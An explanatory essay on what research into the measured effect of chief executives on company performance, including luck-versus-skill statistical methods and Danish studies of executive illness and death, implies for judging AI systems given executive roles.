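# What research on the impact of chief executives implies for evaluating AI in leadership roles

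## What does a chief executive do, and what would it mean for an AI to do it?

A chief executive, or CEO, is the most senior manager of a company. The CEO decides from day to day how the company uses its money and people, proposes its strategy, and answers to a board of directors for the results. An AI executive is an AI system that makes decisions a chief executive or another top manager would normally make, whatever its legal title. Companies and researchers have begun to test such systems in simulated businesses and a few small real ones, and some chief executives of the largest technology companies expect AI to do their own job one day.

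### Who decides what in a company

Shareholders own the company. They elect its directors and vote on a few major matters, such as a merger or a change to the founding charter. They do not choose suppliers or set prices, and in most large companies the board picks the chief executive.

Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware. Section 141(a) of the state's *General Corporation Law* requires a company's business to "be managed by or under the direction of a board of directors". Directors meet several times a year and often have other jobs, so most boards rely on the words "under the direction of" and hand the running of the company to a chief executive. They keep the power to hire, pay and dismiss the chief executive, and to approve the strategy, the budget and the biggest deals.

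How much a chief executive may do alone varies by company. Delaware's section 142, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Delaware § 142* (2026), lets each company set its officers' titles and duties in its bylaws or by board resolution. One chief executive might be free to sign a $50 million contract, while another needs the board's consent above $5 million. The chief executive then delegates parts of this authority to others, such as a finance chief or a factory manager, each with a limit and a duty to report back. The board and the chief executive can each withdraw the authority they have delegated.

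Details differ between countries (large German companies, for instance, have two boards). But the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has an international standard, the Principles of Corporate Governance, which it adopted in 1999 and last revised in June 2023 (OECD, 2023).

*Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Huamani and Madhani, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the board of Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, rejected Huang's offer to return after a scandal, then days later put him back in place of the interim chief executive, Colette Kress. President Trump had called for the reinstatement and took credit for it: "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do." If Trump's account is right, someone outside the company's chain of authority had a large part in a decision that formally belonged to the directors, so a company's formal structure can be a poor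 guide to who actually decides.

### Three claims that sound like one

"An AI can do a chief executive's job" can mean three things. The task claim is that an AI can perform the tasks that make up the job, such as analysing a market, drafting a budget or writing to the staff. The results claim is that an AI can make a chief executive's decisions, month after month, and that the company will do well because of them. The office claim is that an AI can hold the post itself, with its legal powers and duties. People frequently switch between these claims, even though evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

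Suppose a manufacturer owns a factory that loses money. An AI receives the accounts and writes a report on whether to close the factory, including the expected savings, the redundancy costs, a timetable and a letter to the 400 workers. Experienced executives compare this report with one by a human colleague, without knowing which is which, and prefer the AI's. Their preference is good evidence for the task claim, at least for this task.

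This test leaves the results claim open. Somebody had already decided that the factory needed attention and chosen which documents to supply. A chief executive has to notice the factory herself, perhaps in a week when she is also dealing with a lawsuit and a failing product. The accounts may not show that the largest customer buys from this plant because the customer's engineers can drive there in twenty minutes. She also has to carry out the decision, and the best people at the other factories may take the closure as a warning and leave. A panel grading reports sees none of this. Supporting the results claim would require letting the AI decide many such matters over a long enough period, then comparing the company with how it would have fared otherwise.

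Even if the results claim is true, and over ten years the AI's decisions have made the company richer than any available human's would have, the office claim doesn't follow. Someone still has to sign the closure papers with legal effect, owe loyalty to the company rather than to the firm that supplied the AI, and bear the consequences if the closure turns out to be unlawful. This part of the job can be very personal. Huamani and Madhani noted that as Huang took up his post again, he was due to sit for an interview with three congressional committees the following week. Ten years of profits would not settle whether the law lets an AI hold an office at all.

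A company can give an AI a senior title, as a few have, while people still make every decision. The title is then no evidence of how good the AI's decisions are. An AI that is bad at some of an executive's tasks could also still get good results, if those tasks matter little or a person takes them over. Evaluating the AI therefore depends largely on knowing which of an executive's tasks make a difference to the company.

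### How far people let go

Saying that an AI "runs" a company also leaves unclear how much it may do without asking. An AI that advises can recommend closing a factory, and a person decides. An AI that acts subject to approval can prepare the entire closure, including the notices and the letters cancelling supply contracts, but a person must agree before anything happens. An AI that acts alone within limits might cut shifts, change prices or end a supply contract worth less than $1 million a year without permission, but it would have to take a factory closure to the board.

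Human chief executives also act alone within limits, since no board gives them unlimited authority. The word "autonomous" therefore means little when applied to an AI executive unless we know the limits of its authority and how quickly someone would notice if it exceeded them.

A modest use of AI is to inform a human chief executive who still makes the decisions. According to Huxiu's *21世纪最伟大的CEO，会是一个AI吗？* ("Will the greatest CEO of the 21st century be an AI?", 2026), Kai-Fu Lee, who heads the Chinese company 01.AI, has built a "Kaifu AI" that gathers the important points from meetings he did not attend, along with a ledger that tracks whether managers keep their promises. PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026) described a much more ambitious plan by the startup Skyfall AI to buy a company and give an AI real authority, with the aim of doubling the company's revenue.

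The essay in Huxiu treats such arrangements as historical stages. The AI starts as the chief executive's assistant, is then authorised to stand in for some of the chief executive's functions, and finally makes the core decisions while the human keeps a ceremonial role. Companies may follow that path, but they need not go through the stages in order or be at only one of them. The same AI could set prices alone, hire staff subject to approval and only advise on factories.

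How much a company delegates to an AI also affects what one can learn from a good year. If an AI makes 100 proposals, a human manager rejects the 20 that look worst, and the company prospers, both contributed to the success. Nobody knows how the company would have done if all 100 had gone through. Just one of the rejected proposals might have ruined it, or the manager may have rejected the best ideas. A manager who approves 200 proposals a day without reading them is no longer deciding anything, and the AI is in effect acting alone, whatever the company's rules call the arrangement.

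### Who says that AI can do the job

Emmett Shear, who was interim chief executive of OpenAI for a few days in November 2023, wrote that year that most of a chief executive's job could be automated, apart from the occasional key decision. Two years later, chief executives with much longer tenures were making similar remarks about their own jobs. Sundar Pichai, who heads Google and its parent company, Alphabet, told the BBC in November 2025 that a chief executive's work is "maybe one of the easier things" that AI could eventually take over, as quoted in NDTV's *CEO Role 'One Of The Easier Things' AI Will Play* (2025). On its face this is the task claim, though Pichai hedged it and gave no date.

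In *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (October 2025), the economist Tyler Cowen asked Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, how to reorganise an institution around AI. Altman answered that it would be to his shame if OpenAI were not "the first big company run by an AI CEO". When Cowen suggested that he must mean parts of it, such as the finance department, Altman said he meant the whole company, eventually. He said AI might run most of one sizeable division within a few years.

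Cowen then objected that the public role of a chief executive is becoming more important. Altman replied that he could keep the public-facing part of the job while the AI handled "actually making the good decisions". He also expected people to keep trusting other people more than AI, even where this is irrational. He thought society and the company's staff might therefore take much longer to become comfortable with the arrangement than the AI would take to become good at deciding. Altman's position is the results claim, with a human still doing at least part of the job.

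By February 2026 Altman seemed to be making the office claim as well. Agarwal (2026), reporting on his interview with Forbes, wrote that Altman ultimately wants to hand the leadership of OpenAI to an AI system. The same month, in New Delhi, Altman said that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would at some point run a major company better "than any executive, certainly me". Angelo (2026), in *Sam Altman says not even the CEO’s job is safe from AI*, also quoted his belief that early versions of superintelligence might be only a couple of years away. The New Delhi remark is a weaker claim than it sounds, because a system that outdoes people at practically everything will, more or less by definition, outdo them at running companies too. A board would want to know how well a system short of superintelligence does the job.

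The fullest denial comes from Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, whose objections concern liability and control more than the quality of an AI's decisions. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2025, he argued that nobody can deploy very capable AI today unless a human indemnifies it (agrees to cover the losses it causes). In his view, even the most powerful AI acts on authority that a human has delegated to it, and no society will let that human escape blame by saying "AI did that". Patel asked what minimum assurance he would want before letting AI agents run a random Fortune 500 company. Nadella talked about permissions and guarantees that the system stays inside a sandbox, a closed computing environment that limits what it can affect, but did not mention evidence of business skill.

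Later that year, Nadella called the idea of companies managed entirely by AI "sort of too far-fetched for me", according to Benzinga's *Satya Nadella Says Don't Expect Fully AI-Run Companies Anytime Soon* (2025). He reasoned that even highly automated data centres need a lot of human work to build and install. That seems right about data centres, but it is an argument against a company without people, and an AI chief executive could have thousands of human employees.

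Altman is mostly forecasting how good an AI chief executive's decisions will be, while Nadella is mostly asking who will be liable for them, so they disagree less than the headlines suggest. They do disagree about Altman's succession plan, at least if it leaves no human who answers for the AI. Both men lead companies that sell AI, so the optimistic forecasts warrant some caution. Their experience as chief executives should give some weight to what they say about the job's tasks. It should give less weight to what they say about results, because the evidence for that claim would have to come from comparing outcomes.

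### Telling a leader's effect from luck

Such a comparison starts from a counterfactual, which is what would have happened if one thing had been different. Suppose the manufacturer closes its factory and profit rises by $10 million the next year. Demand was recovering anyway, and profit would have risen by $14 million with the factory open. The causal effect of the closure is the actual outcome minus the counterfactual one, 10 − 14 = −4, so the closure cost the company $4 million even though profit rose. Nobody can observe the $14 million increase, so an evaluator has to estimate it, for example from similar companies that kept their factories open.

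To measure an executive's effect, one must also say who or what would have been in charge instead. Varghese's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* reports that Nvidia's shares jumped by more than 30% when Huang came back. Huang had not yet done anything in the restored post, so the jump measures at most the gap between what investors expected with him and what they had expected with Kress or some other successor. A different successor would have meant a different gap. Other news that day may also have contributed to the jump, including Trump's statement that his administration had told Nvidia it had no national security concerns about the return.

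Noise can be described by its variance, which measures how widely a set of numbers spreads around its average. To calculate it, we square each number's distance from the average and then average the squares. Yearly profits of $8, $10 and $12 million have an average of $10 million and a variance of about 2.7. Profits of $0, $10 and $20 million have the same average but a variance of about 67. The square root of the variance, called the standard deviation, is easier to picture because it is in the original units. Here the standard deviations are about $1.6 million and $8.2 million.

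A large variance can hide a real effect. Suppose that a chief executive adds $4 million a year to a company whose profit varies, for reasons unrelated to her, with a standard deviation of $30 million. If the years are independent, averaging over *n* of them reduces the noise to $30/√*n* million. A common rough standard for taking a result seriously is that the effect be at least twice as large as the noise. She would have to stay in the post for 225 years to meet that standard, even if we knew exactly what the company would have earned on average without her.

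Researchers can get around this by pooling data on many companies and executives, but boards do not choose executives at random. A company in trouble may hire a turnaround specialist, who may then get credit for a recovery that would have happened anyway.

Researchers who study human executives have worked on these problems for decades. They have had to judge leaders by noisy results, in companies whose history happens only once. They have developed methods for doing this and learned a fair amount about how those methods fail. Some of this is easier with an AI executive, because the same system can run a simulated company hundreds of times, but a real company still can't be rerun. If it has a good year under an AI, the credit might belong to the AI, to the market or to the manager who rejected the AI's worst proposals. Separating these explanations requires the same kinds of comparison that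 researchers have had to make for human chief executives.

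## How much of a company's performance can be traced to its chief executive?

The CEO effect is the share of the variation in company performance that researchers can statistically attribute to differences between chief executives. They estimate it by pooling the records of hundreds or thousands of chief executives. Published estimates for American companies range from almost nothing to more than a fifth, and researchers disagree mostly about how much of the apparent effect is luck.

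### Dividing up the variation

The sociologists Stanley Lieberson and James O'Connor published the first study of this kind in 1972. It covered 13 industries over 20 years, with 3,340 company-years, each a single company's result for one year. Few companies used the title "chief executive" at the time, so Lieberson and O'Connor counted a new president or chairman as a change of leader. Quigley and Hambrick (2015), in *Has the “CEO Effect” Increased in Recent Decades?*, thought this almost certainly put many errors into the data.

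The method, variance decomposition, divides the variation in results among sources such as year, industry, company and chief executive. Researchers most often measure performance by return on assets, which is a company's profit as a percentage of the value of everything it owns. They first predict each result from the average for its year, which captures booms and recessions. Then they add the averages for each industry, each company and each chief executive, in that order. At each stage they calculate R-squared, the share of the variance that the predictions account for, and attribute the increase to the factor they just added.

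Suppose that, after allowing for year and industry, a company earns returns of 4%, 6% and 5% under one chief executive and 8%, 10% and 9% under the next. The company's average is 7%, and the squared differences from it add up to 28. The squared differences from each executive's own average, 5% and 9%, add up to only 4. The executives therefore account for 24 of the 28, or 86% of the variation within this company.

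Real companies are much less tidy. Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, cite a 2007 study by Crossland and Hambrick as typical. For return on assets in American companies, it attributed 3.6% of the variance to the year, 11.8% to the industry, 19.1% to the company and 13.4% to the chief executive. That leaves 52.1% unexplained. (Quigley and Graffin give the unexplained part as 47.9%, but that is the sum of the four explained shares.)

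The result depends heavily on the order of the stages. In Quigley and Graffin's data, the chief executive accounted for 18.0% of the variance when they added executives last and 52.8% when they added them first. Almost every executive ran only one company, so the analysis credits whichever is added first with all the variance the two share. Adding executives last is the cautious choice, but it can understate their effect. If one excellent person runs a company for most of the period, the analysis attributes much of her contribution to the company.

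A CEO effect of 13% does not mean that chief executives produce 13% of profits. It measures how much they differ, and a terrible executive raises it as much as a brilliant one. If all chief executives were equally good, the effect would be zero, even if every company would collapse without one. (Studies of what happens when an executive dies or falls ill come closer to that second question.)

Percentages of variance also make effects look smaller than they are, because variance is in squared units. In one of Quigley and Graffin's models, chief executives account for 13.7 of a total variance of 62.8. The square root of 13.7 is 3.7, so an executive one standard deviation better than average would add 3.7 percentage points to return on assets each year. The average return in that sample was 4.6%. Even if chief executives accounted for 3.9% of the variance, one of the lowest published figures,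 the same difference would be worth about 1.6 points.

### An effect that seems to have grown

Quigley and Hambrick analyzed 18,467 company-years of data from 1,015 American companies between 1950 and 2009. The share of the variance in return on assets attributed to the chief executive rose from 7.8% in 1950–1969 to 10.8% in 1970–1989 and 15.7% in 1990–2009, while the share attributed to industry fell from 16.1% to 3.5%. The chief executive's share also rose for return on sales and for the ratio of a company's market value to its book value.

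The study offers several possible reasons for the rise in the CEO effect, without testing them. From the late 1970s, shareholders pressed executives to take bigger risks. Competition became faster, and executives had more options, such as foreign markets and outsourcing. These changes would give executives more discretion (freedom to change what the company does), and so more room to do unusually well or badly. But the unexplained share of the variance also rose, from 22.9% to 46.7%. Profits had become much noisier, and noise can inflate the CEO effect.

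### The random-number test

In 2014 the management researcher Markus Fitza showed how large this inflation can be. He applied the usual method to real data and found a CEO effect of 17.7%. Then he kept the years, industries, companies and executives the same but replaced every return on assets with a random number, which no executive could have influenced. Over 100 trials, the method still gave an average CEO effect of 13.3%.

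The reason is that an average fits the data it was calculated from more closely than the true average does. In *n* years of pure noise with variance *σ*², the squared distances from the true average have an expected sum of *nσ*². The squared distances from the calculated average have an expected sum of only (*n* − 1)*σ*², because that average has shifted towards the values that happened to occur. Each extra label (a year, company or executive whose average the researcher calculates) therefore removes about one *σ*² of noise. With *N* company-years of pure noise, adding *k* labels appears to explain about *kσ*²/*Nσ*² = *k*/*N* of the variance.

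Quigley and Graffin repeated the test with 20,348 company-years, 1,399 companies and 3,627 executives. One executive per company adds no information, since that executive's average can be calculated from the averages of the company and its other executives. That leaves *k* = 3,627 − 1,399 = 2,228 extra labels. The formula gives 2,228/20,348, or 11%, and their random data gave 11.0%. The formula also reproduces the other shares they found in random data, such as 5.8% for companies.

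Fitza reported 2,634 executives, a number Quigley and Graffin thought was too low for 1,425 companies and probably a typo. But 2,634 divided by his 19,746 company-years is 13.3%, the same as his result, so he may have reported the number of extra labels rather than the number of people.

Fitza concluded that most of the CEO effect was chance. He subtracted 13.8%, the top of the margin of error around the effect he found in random data, from 17.7%, which left 3.9%. This subtracts too much. His random data was all noise, but only part of the variation in real profits is noise, so executive labels explain less of that variation by chance. In Quigley and Graffin's real data, noise makes up about 54% of the variance after correcting for the number of labels. The executive labels should explain 11% of that by chance, or about 6 percentage points. Subtracting 6 from Quigley and Graffin's uncorrected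 estimate of 18.0% leaves a CEO effect of about 12%.

Quigley and Graffin made a similar correction using adjusted R-squared, a standard statistic. Its formula is 1 − (1 − *R*²)(*N* − 1)/(*N* − *p*), where *p* is the total number of averages the researcher calculated. Adjusted R-squared rises only when a new label improves the predictions by more than chance would. With this correction, chief executives accounted for 13.0% of the variance in the real data and 0.0% in the random data.

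They also used a multilevel model, which treats executives' contributions as draws from a single distribution instead of calculating a separate average for each executive. It estimates how wide that distribution is, allowing for chance differences between averages taken over only a few years. The estimated executive effect was 21.8% in the real data and 0.1% in the random data. The first figure is higher than 13.0%, probably because the multilevel model no longer credits the company with all the variation that could be due to either the company or the executive.

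| Method | CEO effect, real data | CEO effect, random data |
|---|---|---|
| R-squared, Fitza's 2014 study | 17.7% | 13.3% |
| R-squared, Quigley and Graffin | 18.0% | 11.0% |
| Adjusted R-squared, Quigley and Graffin | 13.0% | 0.0% |
| Multilevel model, Quigley and Graffin | 21.8% | 0.1% |

The *k*/*N* problem also affects the historical trend. If executive labels pick up a fixed fraction of the noise and the noise doubles, the measured CEO effect will rise even if executives matter no more than before. This probably explains some of the increase from 7.8% to 15.7%. But Quigley and Hambrick's multilevel estimates also rose, from 13.8% to 22.9%, and the number of labels does not explain that increase.

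### Luck that lasts

Quigley and Graffin were right about random numbers, but they said they had not addressed Fitza's second objection, which was that some luck lasts for years and happens to coincide with one executive's time in office. In the example above, returns rose from about 5% to about 9% when the second chief executive took over. If a rival's factory had burned down that month and taken three years to rebuild, that could explain the rise even if the two executives were equally able. Adjusting for the number of labels would not help, because the difference between the two periods is real even though the executive did not cause it.

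Quigley and Graffin mentioned Mary Barra, who inherited a recall of faulty ignition switches when she became head of General Motors. A new chief executive might also benefit from a product developed under her predecessor. These inherited problems and advantages may even out over a long career, but Carrier Management (2015) reported Fitza's point that the average chief executive stays only about four years.

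Quigley and Graffin replied that luck can also hide real differences, by making a good executive look ordinary, and that these effects most likely cancel out over many executives. They do cancel out in an average, but not in a variance. Good and bad luck both spread results out, so if luck is unrelated to skill, its variance adds to the variance of skill. Lasting luck therefore inflates the CEO effect on average, however many executives are in the sample.

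Fitza's first test used independent random numbers, so a good year was as likely to follow a bad year as a good one. Fitza (2017), in *How much do CEOs really matter?*, argued that chance does not affect companies this way. With more realistic assumptions, he found the effect of chief executives "almost indistinguishable" from the effect of chance, whichever estimation method he used.

How much difference persistence makes is easy to work out. Suppose luck moves a company's profit with a standard deviation of $10 million a year. If the years are independent, average luck over a five-year tenure has a standard deviation of 10/√5, or $4.5 million. Now suppose that a fraction *ρ* of each year's luck carries over into the next. The variance of the five-year average becomes

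(*σ*²/25) × [5 + 2(4*ρ* + 3*ρ*² + 2*ρ*³ + *ρ*⁴)].

With *ρ* = 0.7 this is 0.62*σ*², so the standard deviation is $7.8 million. Any two years in the same tenure now have an average correlation of 0.52. A researcher who assumes that the years are independent, even in a multilevel model, can mistake as much as half of the variance in luck for differences between executives. *Benchmarking Historical Corporate Performance* (2009) avoids this mistake by building persistence into its statistical model, which allows for long runs of good or bad results "due simply to luck".

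A good executive can produce a run of good years, and so can luck, so treating all persistence in performance as chance assumes that executives don't matter. Timing helps to separate the two causes, because an executive's influence should begin and end roughly with her tenure, while a lucky streak need not end when the board appoints someone new.

Rönkkö, Maheshwaree and Schmidt (2023), in *The CEO effect and performance variation over time*, used this idea in a multilevel model that lets one year's luck carry over into the next. They concluded that there is no warrant for claiming that the CEO effect is nearly indistinguishable from chance. They also rejected some of the largest estimates. Hambrick and Quigley (2014) had argued that the usual methods understate executives' influence, and they found a much larger effect with their own "CEO in context" technique. Keller, Glaum and colleagues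 (2023), in *The “CEO in context” technique revisited*, applied it to a bigger American sample and again found a large effect. But Rönkkö and colleagues argue that the larger effect is spurious. If they are right, applying the technique to more companies would only repeat the error.

### Shuffling the leaders

Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, allow for luck that persists over time without having to specify how long it lasts. They first use R-squared to measure how well the identities of a company's leaders explain its results. Then they shuffle the order of the leaders many times, keeping each term unbroken and at its original length, and recalculate R-squared each time. If leaders make a difference, the real order should fit the results better than most of the shuffled ones.

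In the simplest case, Ann leads a company for two years and Bob leads it for the third. The only other possible order puts Bob in the first year and Ann in the last two. If Ann and Bob really differ, the first two years should resemble each other, and the real order will tend to fit better. If they don't differ, either order is equally likely to fit better, even when luck carries over from year to year. Both orders have the same number of labels, so both pick up the same amount of noise on average.

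Data on American mayors show why a comparison with shuffled leaders is necessary. Mayors' identities seem to account for 60.8% of the variation in employment growth across cities, but shuffled mayors account for 60.6%. Using adjusted R-squared lowers the shuffled figure only to 52.5%. This adjustment, which Quigley and Graffin relied on, works for independent noise but fails when results have trends or long swings.

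Berry and Fowler applied the test to politicians, chief executives and sports coaches. The last column of the selection below gives the share of shuffles that fitted better than the real order. Researchers conventionally treat a value under 0.05 as evidence of a real effect.

| Leaders and outcome | R-squared, real order | R-squared, shuffled (average) | Shuffles that fitted better |
|---|---|---|---|
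| National leaders, economic growth | 27.5% | 24.4% | 0.003 |
| US mayors, employment | 60.8% | 60.6% | 0.429 |
| Chief executives, return on assets | 13.6% | 14.7% | 0.411 |
| Chief executives, cash holdings | 16.9% | 14.8% | 0.030 |
| American football coaches (NFL), wins | 35.0% | 31.8% | 0.015 |
| Basketball coaches (NBA), wins | 41.5% | 31.5% | less than 0.001 |

National leaders affected economic growth, at least outside stable democracies. State governors seemed to affect some taxes and crime but not incomes or employment. Coaches mattered in every sport. Berry and Fowler also tested whether chief executives affected nine outcomes at nearly 600 large American companies, including investment, debt and profitability. They found a statistically significant effect only on cash holdings. Even that result is weak, because nine independent tests have about a 37% chance of producing at least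 one such result by luck.

This is the best evidence against a large CEO effect, but it doesn't show that chief executives are unimportant. Berry and Fowler point out that companies may choose chief executives so carefully that most appointees perform about equally well. The test also assumes that leaders affect results only while they are in office, so it could miss the effect of an executive whose investments improve results after she leaves.

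The test can also miss small effects. In simulations, it reliably detected leader effects that accounted for 15% of the variance in most settings, but not effects of 5%. The simulations used independent noise, while real profits have longer swings, so the test may be somewhat weaker in practice. Boards also dismiss executives after bad years, which could make luck coincide with tenures, but Berry and Fowler found that the link between results and departures among chief executives was too weak to distort the test much.

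Coaches also show how long it takes to recognise an individual's skill, even where leaders clearly matter. Bill Belichick's first 17 seasons with the New England Patriots were so good that luck alone produced an equal record in only 5 of 10,000 simulated leagues. But using only coaches' first four seasons, Berry and Fowler could not show that any coach in the history of the NFL was better than average. Adam Walsh had the best first season, in 1945, but in 62% of simulated leagues where all coaches were equally good, at least one matched him. Walsh had a mediocre second season and never coached professionally again. After four good years, a board usually knows less about the skill of its executive, human or AI, than a football club knows about its coach's, because a company has nothing like a weekly game against a known opponent.

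### Executives who change companies

Another way to separate executives from their circumstances is to follow them from one company to another. If an executive borrows heavily at two unrelated companies, the borrowing is more likely to reflect the executive's own habits. In *Managing with Style*, Bertrand and Schoar (2003) tracked just over 500 top managers across about 600 large American companies. Each manager had spent at least three years at each of two or more companies. The sample included finance chiefs and heads of divisions, and only 117 managers moved from one chief executive job to another.

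In simplified form, their model was

*y* = year + company + *βX* + manager + error,

where *y* is an outcome such as debt or return on assets, and *X* stands for things that change over time, such as the company's size. The manager term, called a manager fixed effect, is whatever a manager seems to add at every company where she works. Adding these terms raised adjusted R-squared by more than four percentage points on average, by more than five for return on assets, and by about 11 for the number of acquisitions. A manager in the top quarter raised return on assets by about three percentage points, and one in the bottom quarter lowered it by about as much.

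Two further checks seem more persuasive than these gains. Managers whose first company had one percentage point more debt than expected tended to have about half a point more at their second, a pattern that noise at the first company should not produce. Bertrand and Schoar also pretended that each manager had joined the second company three years earlier than she did. The relationship almost vanished, so the second company had usually not adopted the manager's habits before she arrived.

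They did not claim to have measured the causal effect of managers. A board that has decided to buy up competitors may look for a manager with a history of acquisitions, who then carries out a change that would have happened under somebody else. The timing check makes this explanation less likely but can't exclude it, since a board might wait for the new manager before it starts buying.

Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023), in *Revisiting managerial "style"*, tried to repeat the study and generally got weaker results. They then randomly assigned managers' periods of employment to companies where those managers had never worked. The manager terms generally explained as much as before, although they should have lost most of their explanatory power if they captured real habits. Jarosiewicz and Ross concluded that much of the apparent effect of managers may be a statistical artefact, though they allowed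 that style might exist in forms too complex for financial accounts to show.

Carow (2024), in *A critical assessment of the two-way fixed-effects model*, partly defended the method. He simulated companies in which managers really did differ, then scrambled them in the same way. Where few managers changed companies, the scrambled data often did about as well as the real data, so a researcher could wrongly conclude that managers had no effect. He recommends first simulating results with a known effect to find out how much scrambling should matter in a particular dataset. This precaution is sensible but may do little to support the 2003 findings, because every manager whose effect Bertrand and Schoar estimated had changed companies.

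More recent work still reports manager effects. Schoar and her colleagues found that managers influence how strongly a company's shares move with the whole market, and that this influence is greater in smaller companies and those without an independent board. This pattern would fit the idea that managers with more discretion have more influence. It is harder to explain as a purely statistical artefact, although data from small companies are often noisier too.

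Labour economists have the same problem when they estimate how much of a worker's pay depends on the employer. In *A Users' Guide to Uncovering Worker and Firm Effects* (2026), which covers five countries, correcting for the large number of labels lowers employers' share of the variance in pay from 12–24% to 5–17%. Persistence from year to year can also inflate the estimates. In *Leave-out estimation of variance components* (2018), the estimated effect of employers fell considerably when the correction treated a worker's whole time at one employer as a single block instead of treating each year separately. Berry and Fowler guard against the same error by keeping each leader's term in one piece.

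### What each side has established

Recent research has mostly examined when chief executives matter more, and has not settled how much they matter in general. *Does the CEO effect differ in times of crisis?* (Kleindienst, Haj Youssef and colleagues, 2024) covers more than 23,000 American company-years between 2003 and 2017. The CEO effect on accounting measures of performance fell during the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and then recovered, while the effect on a stock-market measure rose and then fell. Chinese companies showed a similar pattern. Kleindienst and colleagues think that executives had fewer options when money was scarce. That is plausible, but the crisis lasted only about three years, and over so short a period an executive's influence is especially hard to distinguish from a company's lasting good or bad luck.

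Fitza has established that the early studies attributed a lot of noise to leadership, and that luck lasting for years can look like skill. Quigley and Graffin have shown that his original subtraction removed too much, and that independent noise cannot explain the whole effect. Neither 3.9% nor 21.8% is a very reliable estimate, because the first comes from removing too much noise and the second still includes lasting luck. Rönkkö and colleagues' result suggests that the true effect is above zero. If it were well above 15%, Berry and Fowler would probably have found it. For profitability at large American companies, a CEO effect between a few per cent and 15% fits the evidence best, and even the lower end of that range would be worth a lot of money.

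All these estimates describe differences among people whom boards had already selected, most of them after long careers in business. A small CEO effect would mean that boards lose little by appointing one experienced candidate instead of another. An AI executive does not come from that group, so it could still be far better or far worse than any of them.

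## What happens to a company when its chief executive is absent or replaced?

The CEO effect measures differences between chief executives, so it doesn't show how badly companies would do without one. The presence effect is the change in a company's results when its chief executive is at work rather than absent, whoever holds the post. Researchers can't send executives home at random, so they study natural experiments, which are events such as illness or death that take executives away for reasons that have little to do with the business.

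### A week in hospital

*Do CEOs Matter?* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2020) matched the accounts of 12,753 Danish companies from 1996 to 2012 with hospital records. Danish companies must tell the government who their chief executive is, and a national register records the diagnosis and length of each hospital stay. The study compared years in which a chief executive went into hospital with other years in which the same person ran the same company. This avoids the problem that good executives may end up at good companies.

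A chief executive's ten-day hospital stay lowered the company's operating return on assets (which uses profit before interest and tax) by half a percentage point, or 5.8% of its average level. INSEAD, the business school where Bennedsen was a professor, reported a 7% fall in profitability for stays of five to seven days and a fall of one percentage point for stays of ten days or more. These figures would be hard to reconcile if every extra day did the same damage, but it probably doesn't. *Evaluating the Impact of The Boss* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2012), an earlier version of the study with fewer companies, found no significant effect for stays under five days. Companies trailed their industry by 1.0 percentage point for stays of five to nine days, 1.4 points for 10 to 19 days, and 1.7 points for 20 days or more.

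People who have been in hospital usually miss much more than a week of work, which makes a 7% loss more plausible. Danish employees with no hospital stay are absent for an average of seven days a year, and those who spend four to six days in hospital are absent for 39. If executives are similar, a short stay means about a month of extra absence, or roughly a seventh of a working year. Multiplying the loss by seven would not give the cost of a year without a chief executive, because the company would find a replacement in that time.

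Poor company results might also cause long hospital stays. The head of a thriving company may hurry back to work, and the stress of running a failing one may make people ill. Bennedsen and colleagues therefore predicted the length of each stay from how often Danes with the same condition have long stays, which the company's profits can't influence. They also repeated the analysis using only illnesses that medical research does not link to stress. The results held both times, and poor performance did not predict a later hospital stay.

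In the 2020 paper, hospital stays by other senior managers had about half as large an effect as stays by chief executives, though no effect was detected in the 2012 version. The 2020 abstract's wording, that these stays do not have "similar effects", is easy to misread as no effect. Part of what a company loses when its chief executive falls ill may therefore be what it would lose if any senior manager did.

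The main weakness is that these are medium-sized companies, with average sales of about $25 million in the earlier sample. A month's absence may have little effect on a multinational with a finance chief and several divisional heads ready to step in. The estimate also combines the effects of absence and illness, since an executive who has just had surgery may work badly for months after returning.

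### Two imaginary companies

Hollis is a restaurant chain whose chief executive spends the day settling disputes between branches, approving repairs and calming suppliers. Two people have held the job for four years each, and they were equally good at it. The company makes $10 million in an average year, give or take $1 million depending on the economy. If the chief executive is absent for a month, disputes and repairs pile up and the company loses $0.7 million.

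Marden makes toys. Its chief executive decides every January which toys to produce, and the managers do the rest. Profits averaged $8 million a year under the first chief executive, who had poor taste, and $12 million under the second, who had good taste. The economy also moves profits by $1 million. Profits don't change if either executive misses a month in the summer.

| | Hollis | Marden |
|---|---|---|
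| Yearly profit, first executive | $11m, $9m, $11m, $9m | $9m, $7m, $9m, $7m |
| Yearly profit, second executive | $11m, $9m, $11m, $9m | $13m, $11m, $13m, $11m |
| Variance due to the executive | 0% | 80% |
| Loss when the executive misses a month | $0.7m | nothing |

At Marden the total variance is 5, and the difference between the two executives accounts for 4 of that. At Hollis the CEO effect is zero because the executives' averages are identical, even though Hollis is the company that needs its chief executive at work. The effect would still be zero if each executive had once missed a month.

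The Danish results are therefore compatible with a CEO effect of only a few per cent. Companies may resemble Hollis more than Marden, with executives who do necessary work that other experienced people could do about as well. An AI executive could be worth $0.7 million to Hollis just by covering a month when nobody else was available, but that would not show it was as good as either of the people it stood in for.

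### When an executive dies

When a chief executive dies, unlike when one is in hospital, the company gets a new one. The change in results therefore reflects the disruption, the cost of finding a successor and any difference in ability between the two people.

*Do CEOs Matter?* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2010), an earlier working paper with the same title as the hospital study, examined 1,015 deaths of Danish chief executives. Operating return on assets fell by 1.7 percentage points after these deaths, while the deaths of board members had no clear effect. The gap disappeared from the third year after the death. We would expect this at a company like Hollis, which does worse until a successor settles in and then does as well as before. But some of the worst-affected companies may have closed, which would make the recovery look better than it was.

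The same paper also covers deaths in executives' families. Operating return on assets fell by 0.7 percentage points after a death, mostly when the executive had lost a spouse or child. It rose slightly after the death of a mother-in-law, but that could easily be chance. The decline was about as large when the relative was under 16 or over 75, and so unlikely to have worked for the company. Grief and time with family seem to have reduced executives' attention to their work, so the decline is close to a presence effect, although the executives were still in office.

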